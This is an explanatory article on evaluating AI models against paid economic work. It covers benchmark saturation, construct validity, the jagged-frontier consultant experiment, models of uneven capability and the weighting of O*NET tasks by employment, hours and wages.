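# Evaluating AI Models on Real Economic Tasks: Usage Data, Work Benchmarks and the Jagged Frontier

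## The case for testing models on paid work

Work-based evaluation judges an AI model by how well it does tasks that people are paid to do, such as drafting a contract, reconciling accounts or planning how to furnish a flat. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests with text, code or, increasingly, finished documents. AI companies, economists and independent research groups now all publish evaluations of this kind, after years of relying mainly on exams.

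### Exams and how they wore out

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Academic benchmarks use exam-style questions with known answers. The best known is MMLU, which comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues. Students collected its 15,908 questions, in 57 subjects, from free sources online. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as answers. The correct answer is 76. A professional-level question gives the blood results of a man who has just had his thyroid removed and asks which of four damaged vessels would explain them. Every question is multiple choice because free writing is hard to grade, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a "simple-to-evaluate" test.

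Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with about 89.8% for human experts, an estimate based partly on educated guesses. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the best models now match or exceed the human level. A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, appeared in 2024 with ten options per question instead of four. By early 2026 the fifteen leading models all scored above 87% on it, and the best reached 91.2%.

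The name for this is saturation: the top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise one would expect from a test of that length:

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, n is the number of questions, and SE, the standard error of the gap, is √[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n. An S near 1 means the leaders differ by no more than noise. MMLU-Pro has some 12,000 questions, and the fifth-best model in Stanford HAI's ranking scored 88.6% on it. That makes the gap 2.6 points, the standard error about 4 points, and S roughly 0.67.

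Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and more of it in older tests. The count of 29 depends on how their index treats test size. They used the square root of the number of questions (√n) instead of the usual n, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. This treats a test of 12,000 questions as if it had about 110. With the full n, the same MMLU-Pro scores give an index of almost zero. When the researchers recalculated the index for the whole set using n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. It is therefore safer to claim that old tests separate models less well than new ones than to claim that half of all tests are saturated.

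Saturation is not a problem if the test really measures some ability, because a ceiling score then means that models have that ability. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the saturation study, regards it as the worst case when a saturated test measured something else, because people then wrongly believe they have settled whether models have the ability.

### What a score is evidence of

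A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing. A tester can measure a person's height directly but not their intelligence, so they have to choose tasks that stand in for it, and may choose badly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the thing of interest. Its example of a failure is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would handle awkward numbers.

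Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. This last figure matters most for anyone interested in jobs because it concerns what psychologists call ecological validity, or how relevant a test is to the setting in which people will use the ability.

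### The argument

The case for moving from exams to paid work has four steps.

1. A model's ability is uneven. It can do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder to a person.
2. People who write exams choose questions for their difficulty and for ease of grading, not for the place of those questions in anybody's job.
3. So a model's exam average is a poor guide to whether it can do a given piece of useful work.
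4. So whoever wants to know about useful work should test models on that work.

AI models' abilities are uneven across tasks. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. MMLU results showed this unevenness from the start. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, so its average of 43.9% was far from its score in either subject.

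The evidence also supports the claim about how test writers choose what to test. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least in part on exact matching, in which a program checks the model's answer against a stored one. Dropping the exam format doesn't solve the problem. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Agents are AI systems that work inside an environment such as a web browser or a desktop, looking at the result of each action before taking the next. Most of the benchmarking effort had gone into computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management work made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, though they estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They attribute this to "methodological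 convenience", meaning that designers favour work that comes with clear instructions and an automatic check.

The inference to step 3 needs more support. A question can be far removed from a job and still predict performance in it if the two abilities rise together, as abilities in AI models tend to do. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that scores correlate highly even across domains that seem to have little in common. Perhaps models have some general ability, like IQ in people. Or perhaps companies improve each domain separately before every release. In that case, the correlation might well not hold for kinds of work that companies don't train models on, and exam scores would reveal little about that work.

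The correlation is also partly a problem for the exams. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree with each other, but tests of different abilities should give different results to some extent. If law and mathematics scores always rise together, a mathematics score carries little information about mathematics in particular.

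Some models that do well on exams do poorly at work. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single index, and its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the top two models on that index were among six that all fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Results on paid freelance projects are similar. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an AI's work with that of the professional who did the original job. Claude Fable 5, which set a new high on Epoch's index in June 2026, did at least as well as the professional in 16.1% of projects. That was still a large advance on the best result eight months earlier, which The Decoder, a technology news site, gives as 2.5%.

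### Why scores outrun economic effects

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Designers often set a test's difficulty by what earlier models could not do, although the useful comparison is with people. They include only tasks they can easily grade. And developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark, much as a school teaches to the SAT.

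Testing models on paid work solves some of these problems. Comparing a model's work with a professional's sets human performance as the standard, but training to the test can spoil a work benchmark as easily as an exam. Part of the lag between test scores and economic effects may also have nothing to do with measurement. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) points out that major technologies such as the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. A delay in economic effects is therefore weak evidence that a test is flawed.

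Two of Epoch AI's staff disagree about how much blame the tests deserve. In the Epoch podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski discusses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search does not give the answer away. He says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer them to have far bigger effects on the economy than the ones that followed. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, replies that a good GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained questions of that sort, and that people who concluded more were extrapolating. Burnham's logic is right, but it also means that GPQA scores are of limited use for predicting economic effects, since employers seldom need self-contained science questions answered.

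### What exams still do better

Exams are cheaper than tests of real work, which Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) describe in *Self-Building Benchmarks* as costly to develop and keep up to date. Their own remedy was to have AI write exams about work. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers without disputes between graders, and anyone who doubts a result can run the same questions again. Exams are a very good way to find out quickly which of two models is generally stronger, and they also allow comparison over long periods. On the index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026.

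Objective marking is only as reliable as the answer key, though. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% in MMLU's mathematics to 42% in GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. The 42% probably overstates the problem, because the chart labels the figures as precision among 50 questions. This suggests they are shares of the questions that a statistical screen had flagged as suspicious, not of the whole test.

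### Three ways of measuring work

Measuring work requires first deciding what counts as a unit of it. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, and an occupation is a set of tasks. Researchers commonly take both from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists preparing adjusting journal entries, for example, as a task of accountants. A deliverable is the finished product of a task, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan.

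To produce a deliverable, a model usually works as an agent inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and files and lets it take repeated steps. Scaffolds can change scores a good deal, and some apparent model failures may be due to the scaffold. For example, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a scaffold built on a Linux desktop, where Photoshop does not run, so models had to use a less capable program.

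A work benchmark is a set of tasks from paid work, judged by the standards of that work. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, professionals compare a model's deliverable with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Such a test lets researchers compare models with each other and with people on the same tasks, but it leaves out most of what surrounds a job. Brand and Burnham observe that the tasks arrive in one complete prompt, with no back-and-forth and no company policy or strategy to keep in mind. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in GDPval, since a real lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write.

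Usage data, the records of what people ask AI systems to do, has the opposite strengths. It covers millions of tasks that users chose themselves, so researchers don't have to guess which tasks matter. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) treats the rapid growth in use as a sign that models' abilities extend beyond the laboratory. But the record of a conversation generally doesn't show whether the answer was right or whether the user did anything with it, and usage data leaves out work that people never bring to a chatbot. The work it does include is often incomplete. Epoch's polling indicates that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

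Field experiments come closest to answering the question an employer would ask. Researchers randomly give AI to some workers and not to others, then compare what the two groups produce, as they did with management consultants and GPT-4 in 2023. The experiment includes the worker, the tool and the job, and because assignment is random, a difference in output is probably due to the AI. But each experiment covers only a few tasks and takes long enough that the model may be out of date before the results appear. In late 2025, *Thoughts by a non-economist* described field experiments as still very limited, with mixed results.

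The same essay suggests that models can handle only shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that this "messiness tax" may be a constant fraction of the task length they can handle. Suppose a model manages ten-hour tasks on a benchmark and four-hour tasks in an office. If the fraction is constant, the office figure will double to eight hours when the benchmark figure doubles to twenty. Benchmarks would then overstate what models can do but correctly measure how fast they improve. If the fraction grows with task length, benchmarks would overstate the pace of improvement too. To find out which is true, researchers would have to repeat field experiments on the same kind of work with successive models.

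## Uneven capability: the jagged frontier

A model's jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks it does well and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it does badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the phrase to describe the results of the 2023 experiment on management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and it is now the usual name for the unevenness of AI models. The working paper came out in September 2023, and by 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was talking about "artificial jagged intelligence".

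### The consultants' experiment

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some training in writing prompts. About half had to develop a product, and the rest had to solve a business case.

The product was a shoe for an underserved market. Developing it involved 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this sort of work well from simple prompts. In the business case, consultants used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to decide which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked sufficient on its own, but details in the interviews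 changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

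On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. These graders were business students. When people with experience in footwear design regraded the answers, the gain in ratings was slightly larger.

Weaker consultants seem to have gained most from AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports improvements of 31% for consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task and 11% for those in the upper half. These figures compare the same people's scores before and after they got AI, so some of the difference is probably regression to the mean. People who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, even without AI.

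AI made the consultants less accurate on the brand case. The two AI groups together gave the right answer 19 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative drop of about 23%. Training in prompting appears to have made the drop larger, although the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. They started from a case like those BCG uses in job interviews and revised their tasks over several rounds of pretests until each fell on the intended side of the frontier. The experiment therefore can't show how much of a consultant's work lies outside the frontier, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single outside task is a limitation. It does show that skilled people working in their own field could not reliably tell when to distrust the model. They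 were free to ignore GPT-4, and their score would not have dropped if they had done so whenever it was wrong, so the drop reflects misplaced trust as well as the model's error.

The two halves of the experiment also used different grading methods. The shoe tasks had no right answers, so graders judged the quality of the responses. The brand case had a right answer, but separate graders who did not know it also scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. AI users scored higher on this measure, even when their recommendation was wrong. If the researchers had graded the brand case only on quality, as they did the shoe tasks, AI would have seemed to help with both. Some of the contrast between tasks "inside" and "outside" the frontier may therefore come from the difference in grading.

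All these figures are for GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and a current model might well spot the clues in the interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the frontier to keep moving, so a new release may bring any given task inside it.

### Gaps between known points

An average score can mislead people about an uneven tool even if every result behind it is correct. Gans (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

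Picture the tasks in some field laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered points on the line, the AI has the right answer. For a task between two of these points it interpolates: it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value. The true answers follow a random path between the points (a Brownian motion, in which uncertainty grows with distance), so the AI's guess is least reliable in the middle of a gap. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

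d(X − d) / X

This is zero at either end and X/4 in the middle. Its average over the whole gap is X/6.

If the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long. Giving every gap equal weight yields an average error of 1/(6λ). But longer gaps cover more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in one. The gap around a random task is 2/λ long on average, so the average error users meet is 1/(3λ), twice the equal-weight figure.

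Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but the short spans make up only 20% of the bridge's length and the long ones 80%, so the average span that someone crossing it experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In general, the experienced average is the ordinary average times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The bridge has a CV of 0.6, so the multiplier is 1.36. Gaps between random points are more uneven, with a CV of 1 and a multiplier of 2. Equal gaps have a CV of 0, so the two averages are the same.

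The difference can reverse a decision about whether to use the AI. At λ = 10, the equal-weight error is about 0.017 and the experienced error is about 0.033. If the AI is worth using for a firm only when the average error is below 0.025, the firm would adopt it based on the equal-weight error but reject it based on the experienced error. On a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without the AI is worth 0, relying on it for every task is worth about −0.33 per task. Gans's formulas also cover a user who can see each task's expected error in advance and uses the AI only where the expected benefit is positive. For this user, the same AI is worth about +0.26 per task.

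The factor of two depends on strong assumptions. It requires users' tasks to fall evenly along the line, but companies presumably train their models on the kinds of tasks people ask for, which would put more real tasks close to known points. It also requires the evaluator to give short and long gaps equal weight. A benchmark that drew its tasks at random from real work would give the correct figure, 1/(3λ). The theory contains no data on actual models, so it is mainly useful for showing that a test can misjudge an uneven model simply because of how its tasks were sampled.

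### Easy questions that current models still miss

Models far stronger than GPT-4 remain uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers contrast failures on these questions with AI's recent successes, such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest.

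Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the five models scored 100% on the families when allowed several attempts. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that makes random errors on 3% of its attempts will get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). These errors still matter to users, particularly where one task depends on the result of another. Here the models sometimes failed at a task they were capable of, which doesn't fit the picture of a frontier with doable tasks on one side and impossible ones on the other. For an employer, one successful trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a tool will do the task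 reliably.

Like the brand case, the exam proves that models sometimes fail at easy things, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in general. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the designers also looked for "shock value", meaning that a failure had to seem absurd.

But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) points to the same weakness. It has 2,876 short questions about images, chosen because ordinary people can reliably answer them. The best of eight models solved 65.6% within three tries, and no model scored above 27.5% on counting. Models scored far higher on Humanity's First Exam, so the apparent size of the problem depends heavily on the choice of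 questions. Weak perception matters in any paid job that involves reading drawings, charts or screens.

### One general ability

Benchmark scores are correlated, which is a serious objection to the idea of a jagged frontier, since models with very uneven capabilities should not do well or badly on everything at once. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the same models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for about half the variance in scores. All the benchmarks with large weights on that dimension have positive weights, as one would expect if each partly measured the same general ability.

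The correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Epoch AI warns that almost any test will rank models correctly if they were released years apart, so a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with most others. Comparing only recent models could give lower figures.

More importantly, general ability and a jagged frontier can exist together, because a correlation of this kind compares models with one another and doesn't measure how one model's performance varies between tasks. If three models scored 70, 80 and 90 on a science exam and 20, 30 and 40 on reading clocks, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, but every model would score 50 points lower on clocks than on science.

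The formula behind Epoch's combined index makes this clear. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Giving each model a single capability number is compatible with models being uneven, because each benchmark gets its own difficulty, estimated from the models' scores. If all models score poorly on a clock test, for example, that test gets a high D_b. The index therefore doesn't show unevenness that models share, because the benchmark difficulties absorb it.

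The general-ability finding supports using exam averages to choose between models, but it helps much less in deciding which tasks to give them. Predicting a model's score on a new kind of work requires knowing how hard that work is for AI, and its difficulty for people is a poor guide.

### Jagged compared with people

Another objection is that "jagged" may only mean "unlike a human". Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the frontier jagged because tasks that people find about equally hard fall on opposite sides of it. By that standard a pocket calculator is extremely jagged. People would look jagged too if tasks were ranked by how hard they are for computers, since nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face but hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head.

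The objection is right about the definition, and it also reveals a weakness in the experiment. The claim that the shoe tasks and the brand case were similarly hard depends on how the researchers and BCG designed them, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

However, AI's difference from humans is in itself a practical problem for anyone evaluating it at work. Jobs bundle tasks that one person can do, and employers constantly infer one ability from another. BCG screens applicants with cases like the one in the experiment because it expects someone who solves them to be good at much of a consultant's other work. Employers can't assume the same of an AI model that solves these cases.

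Some unevenness exists even without comparing models with people. A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next attempt. In Gans's theory, too, the error rises and falls along the line of tasks, whether or not people would find them equally hard.

### Where the unevenness comes from

One likely cause is training on tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem repeatedly, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works for mathematics problems with known solutions and for code with tests, but it is much harder to apply to a marketing plan. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, argues that models "spike" in ability around checkable fields, with "amusingly jagged" results overall.

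If Karpathy is right, benchmarks would tend to test models where training has made them strongest, because benchmark designers also favour work that can be checked automatically. In Gans's terms, benchmarks would take too many of their questions from the short gaps.

The explanation also bears on why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI calls a world with one general ability "deep" and a world in which developers improve each ability separately "contingent". Besides the general dimension, the scores contain a second, much smaller one, which Epoch calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is some evidence for the contingent world.

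This evidence is weak because the second dimension is only borderline significant and the models at the Claude end of it date from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if ability carried over freely from one field to another. The spending is not conclusive evidence either, because training on many industries might itself produce abilities that carry over.

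Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for a cause inside the models, using networks small enough to check exactly. Each network was given a series of boards, each with four weights placed in five slots, and had to predict the category of the next board. The right prediction depended on the total weight in slot 1 and on earlier boards, but not on the current totals in the other four slots. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot-1 total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time. The network had learned to add up the weights in slot 1, as its training required, but had hardly learned to do so for the other slots.

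A person who could total one slot could total the other four. If large language models learn as these networks did, a correct final answer is poor evidence that a model has the underlying skill in general. The networks had very low average error but failed badly on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test them. Some failures remained even when the network received the exact totals as input, so uneven learning of the underlying skill explains only part of the problem. Tsiokos leaves open whether the result holds in larger systems.

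### Whether progress smooths the frontier

Gans's theory implies that making models bigger and better trained reduces their errors without making their performance more even. Doubling the density of known points halves the average error, but the ratio of long gaps to short ones stays the same. On the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance.

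However, relative unevenness is often the wrong thing to worry about, because a frontier can stay just as jagged while the failures that matter for a particular job disappear. Suppose a bridge's spans are safe only if shorter than 6 metres. Then 80% of the original bridge is unsafe, but all of it is safe after the doubling, although its proportions haven't changed.

Results from Humanity's First Exam suggest that better models are also more consistent. Given several attempts, even the weaker models could solve nearly all the families of questions, but rates of consistent success ranged from 18.6% for the least reliable model to 92.4% for the most reliable.

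*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 versions of AI models 155 open-ended requests, such as to propose an experiment that could detect a new fundamental force. It counted how many ideas each model produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Stronger models produced more ideas on average, but their counts also varied more from request to request, with many ideas on some and very few on others.

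The two findings may differ only because the tests use different scales. Scores on Humanity's First Exam bunch together as models approach the 100% limit, whereas a count of ideas has no upper limit. If a model doubled its count on every question, the spread would also double, even though its relative strengths and weaknesses hadn't changed. Stronger models would be more jagged only if the spread grew faster than the average, and the widening ranges that Mathur and colleagues report don't show whether it did.

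They also tried combining models so that one's strengths would cover another's gaps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed-matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience. Pooled ideas from a group of models scored higher than those of any individual model. Counting distinct ideas favours groups to some extent, because five models are likely to produce more of them than one. For work that has a single right answer, like the brand case, pooling would help only if someone could tell which answer to trust.

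## Dividing work into tasks and weighting them

Models do some tasks better than others, so the choice and weighting of tasks in a test can determine which of two models scores higher. Most researchers who compare AI with paid work start from O*NET's list of tasks and weight each task by some measure of how much work it represents.

### What the task list contains

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O*NET, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Some studies give 1,016 occupations because the classification behind O*NET includes titles that have no task data.

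Lawyers have 22 tasks. One is to draft and review legal documents, such as wills, leases and patent applications. Others are to advise clients about business transactions, analyse the probable outcomes of cases, present evidence in court and supervise legal assistants.

Each task belongs to a single occupation, which makes it hard to compare similar work in different jobs, so O*NET also has several levels of broader work activities that cut across occupations. The level closest to the tasks has roughly 2,000 detailed work activities, according to Equitable Growth's summary of *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. One is studying scripts to determine what a project requires. Intermediate activities are above these, and 41 general ones, such as getting information and working with computers, are near the top.

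Even the most specific level is fairly coarse. Drafting a simple will and drafting a patent application fall under the same task for lawyers, but a model might do one well and the other badly. Its score on the task would then depend on which documents the tester chose.

### Rating tasks by exposure

One way to score a task is to test a model on it. A much cheaper way is to read the task's description and judge whether AI could help. Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), took the cheaper route and rated tasks for exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Their rubric has three main ratings:

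- E1: a language model alone could cut the time for the task by at least half without lowering quality.
- E2: a model alone could not, but software built on top of one could.
- E0: neither could.

A common way to summarise an occupation's exposure is to average its task scores, counting each E1 task as 1, each E2 task as 0.5 and each E0 task as 0. For lawyers, drafting a lease would probably be E1. Analysing the likely outcome of a case might be E2, since the model would need access to a database of precedents, and presenting evidence in court would be E0. If these were a lawyer's only tasks and had equal weight, the occupation's exposure would be 50%.

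The best-known estimate of this kind, quoted by the research group Stanford SALT Lab, is that around 80% of US workers may have at least 10% of their tasks affected by AI, and 19% may have over half affected. These figures describe potential time savings and were produced without running a model on the tasks. The time-saving threshold is also crude, because a task that AI could shorten by 45% gets the same rating as one where AI is useless.

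Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers and found that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all" of the differences in how much people use AI across occupations and tasks (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, full version). High exposure also doesn't mean that a job will disappear.

AI models can now do the rating. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) had models rate every task with the same rubric, given the task's wording, a description of the occupation and the broader work activities the task falls under. Researchers can easily repeat such ratings as AI improves, but the results depend on a model's judgement of what models can do.

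### Combining the scores

Whether the task scores come from tests or from ratings, a benchmark designer usually combines them in a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on task i, wᵢ is the weight of that task, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose model A scores 90% on coding and 40% on clerical work, while model B scores 60% on both. If coding has a weight of 60% and clerical work 40%, A wins by 70 to 60. If coding has a weight of 20% and clerical work 80%, B wins by 60 to 50. They tie when coding has a weight of 40%. Changing the weights affects a model's total only if its scores differ between tasks, so B's total is always 60.

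The usual weights are employment, hours and wages, and they can disagree even within one firm. Imagine a firm with 10 full-time programmers who earn $120,000 a year each and 20 clerks who work half-time for $40,000. The same two models would score as follows:

| Weighted by | Coding | Clerical | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 33% | 67% | 57 | 60 |
| Hours | 50% | 50% | 65 | 60 |
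| Wages | 60% | 40% | 70 | 60 |

Employment weights suit estimates of how many people's work AI could change. Hours are better for estimating how much labour it could save, and wages for estimating what that labour costs employers.

Wage weights have two drawbacks. They count an hour of a manager's work for more than an hour of a carer's, which is reasonable for an investor but less so for a government concerned with workers in general. They also go out of date as AI spreads. Bick and colleagues point out that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while complementary tasks it can't do tend to gain value. An index based on pre-AI wages would therefore give too much weight to tasks that AI has since made less valuable.

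### How long each task takes

Employment and wage statistics cover whole occupations, so researchers have to divide each occupation's weight among its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave "core" tasks a weight of 1 and "supplemental" tasks 0.5. In O*NET, a task is core if at least 67% of workers in the occupation consider it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5. But a high importance rating doesn't mean that a task takes much time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of barbers, who rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important but probably spend far longer cutting hair.

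How often workers do a task doesn't show how much of their time it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, derive task shares from frequency alone. These shares match shares of time only if every task in an occupation takes equally long. Suppose someone answers seven five-minute calls a day and writes one report that takes three hours. Calls make up 88% of the work by frequency but 16% by time.

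Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate the missing durations. For each occupation, they required that

Σ f(t) · w(t) = 7

where f(t) is how many times a day a worker does task t and w(t) is how many hours it takes each time. The total is seven hours because they set aside one hour of an eight-hour day for breaks and other activities. Frequencies came from government surveys of workers. For durations, they first asked a language model directly, but its answers implied more work than people have time for. So they asked it only which of two tasks takes longer, combined the answers into a ranking, and had a program find durations that fitted both the ranking and the seven-hour total.

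Time weights change some occupations' exposure dramatically:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

AI could help massage therapists with treatment plans and records, but these tasks take up little of their day. Actuaries spend most of their day on exposed tasks such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums. Under the new weights, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped out of the top 25. Nine of them were clerical or customer service jobs, and the occupations that replaced the 11 included actuaries, economists and creative writers.

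The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. When 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations ranked their own tasks by duration, their combined rankings resembled the estimated ones about as closely as a typical worker's ranking resembled the group's. But a ranking doesn't show how much longer one task takes than another. The estimated durations also depend on the seven-hour total and on a minimum gap that the researchers imposed between neighbouring tasks. In 64% of occupations, no set of durations satisfied all these conditions, so the researchers dropped part of the ranking. They also didn't compare the final shares with records of how workers spend their time, so the 89% for actuaries could be far from the true share.

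### How little of the economy benchmarks cover

A weighted total can only include tasks that somebody has tested. Wang and colleagues studied 43 agent benchmarks and found that most of the effort had gone into computing and mathematics. They also measured how widely the benchmarks' 72,342 task instances spread across the economy by having a language model match a sample of them to O*NET. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

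Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the types of work. The study sorts occupations into 23 job families, and all its coverage figures for types of work are multiples of 1/23, so 56.5% appears to mean only that at least one task fell into each of 13 families. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not increase coverage by this measure. GDPval reaches 11 families with 220 tasks, whereas SWE-bench, which tests fixing software faults, reaches three with 2,294.

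Wang and colleagues also report that benchmarks concentrate on two of the 41 general work activities, getting information and working with computers, which represent less than 5% of employment. The concentration is real, but the 5% is less striking than it seems, because any two activities would represent 4.9% if employment were spread evenly across all 41.

Mercor's map, published in October 2026, uses a finer measure. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each prompt to every O*NET task that applied. A task counts as covered if it matches at least five prompts, and an occupation counts as covered if it has at least one covered task.

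| Unit | Covered |
|---|---|
| Job families | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| Occupations | 208 of 923 (23%) |
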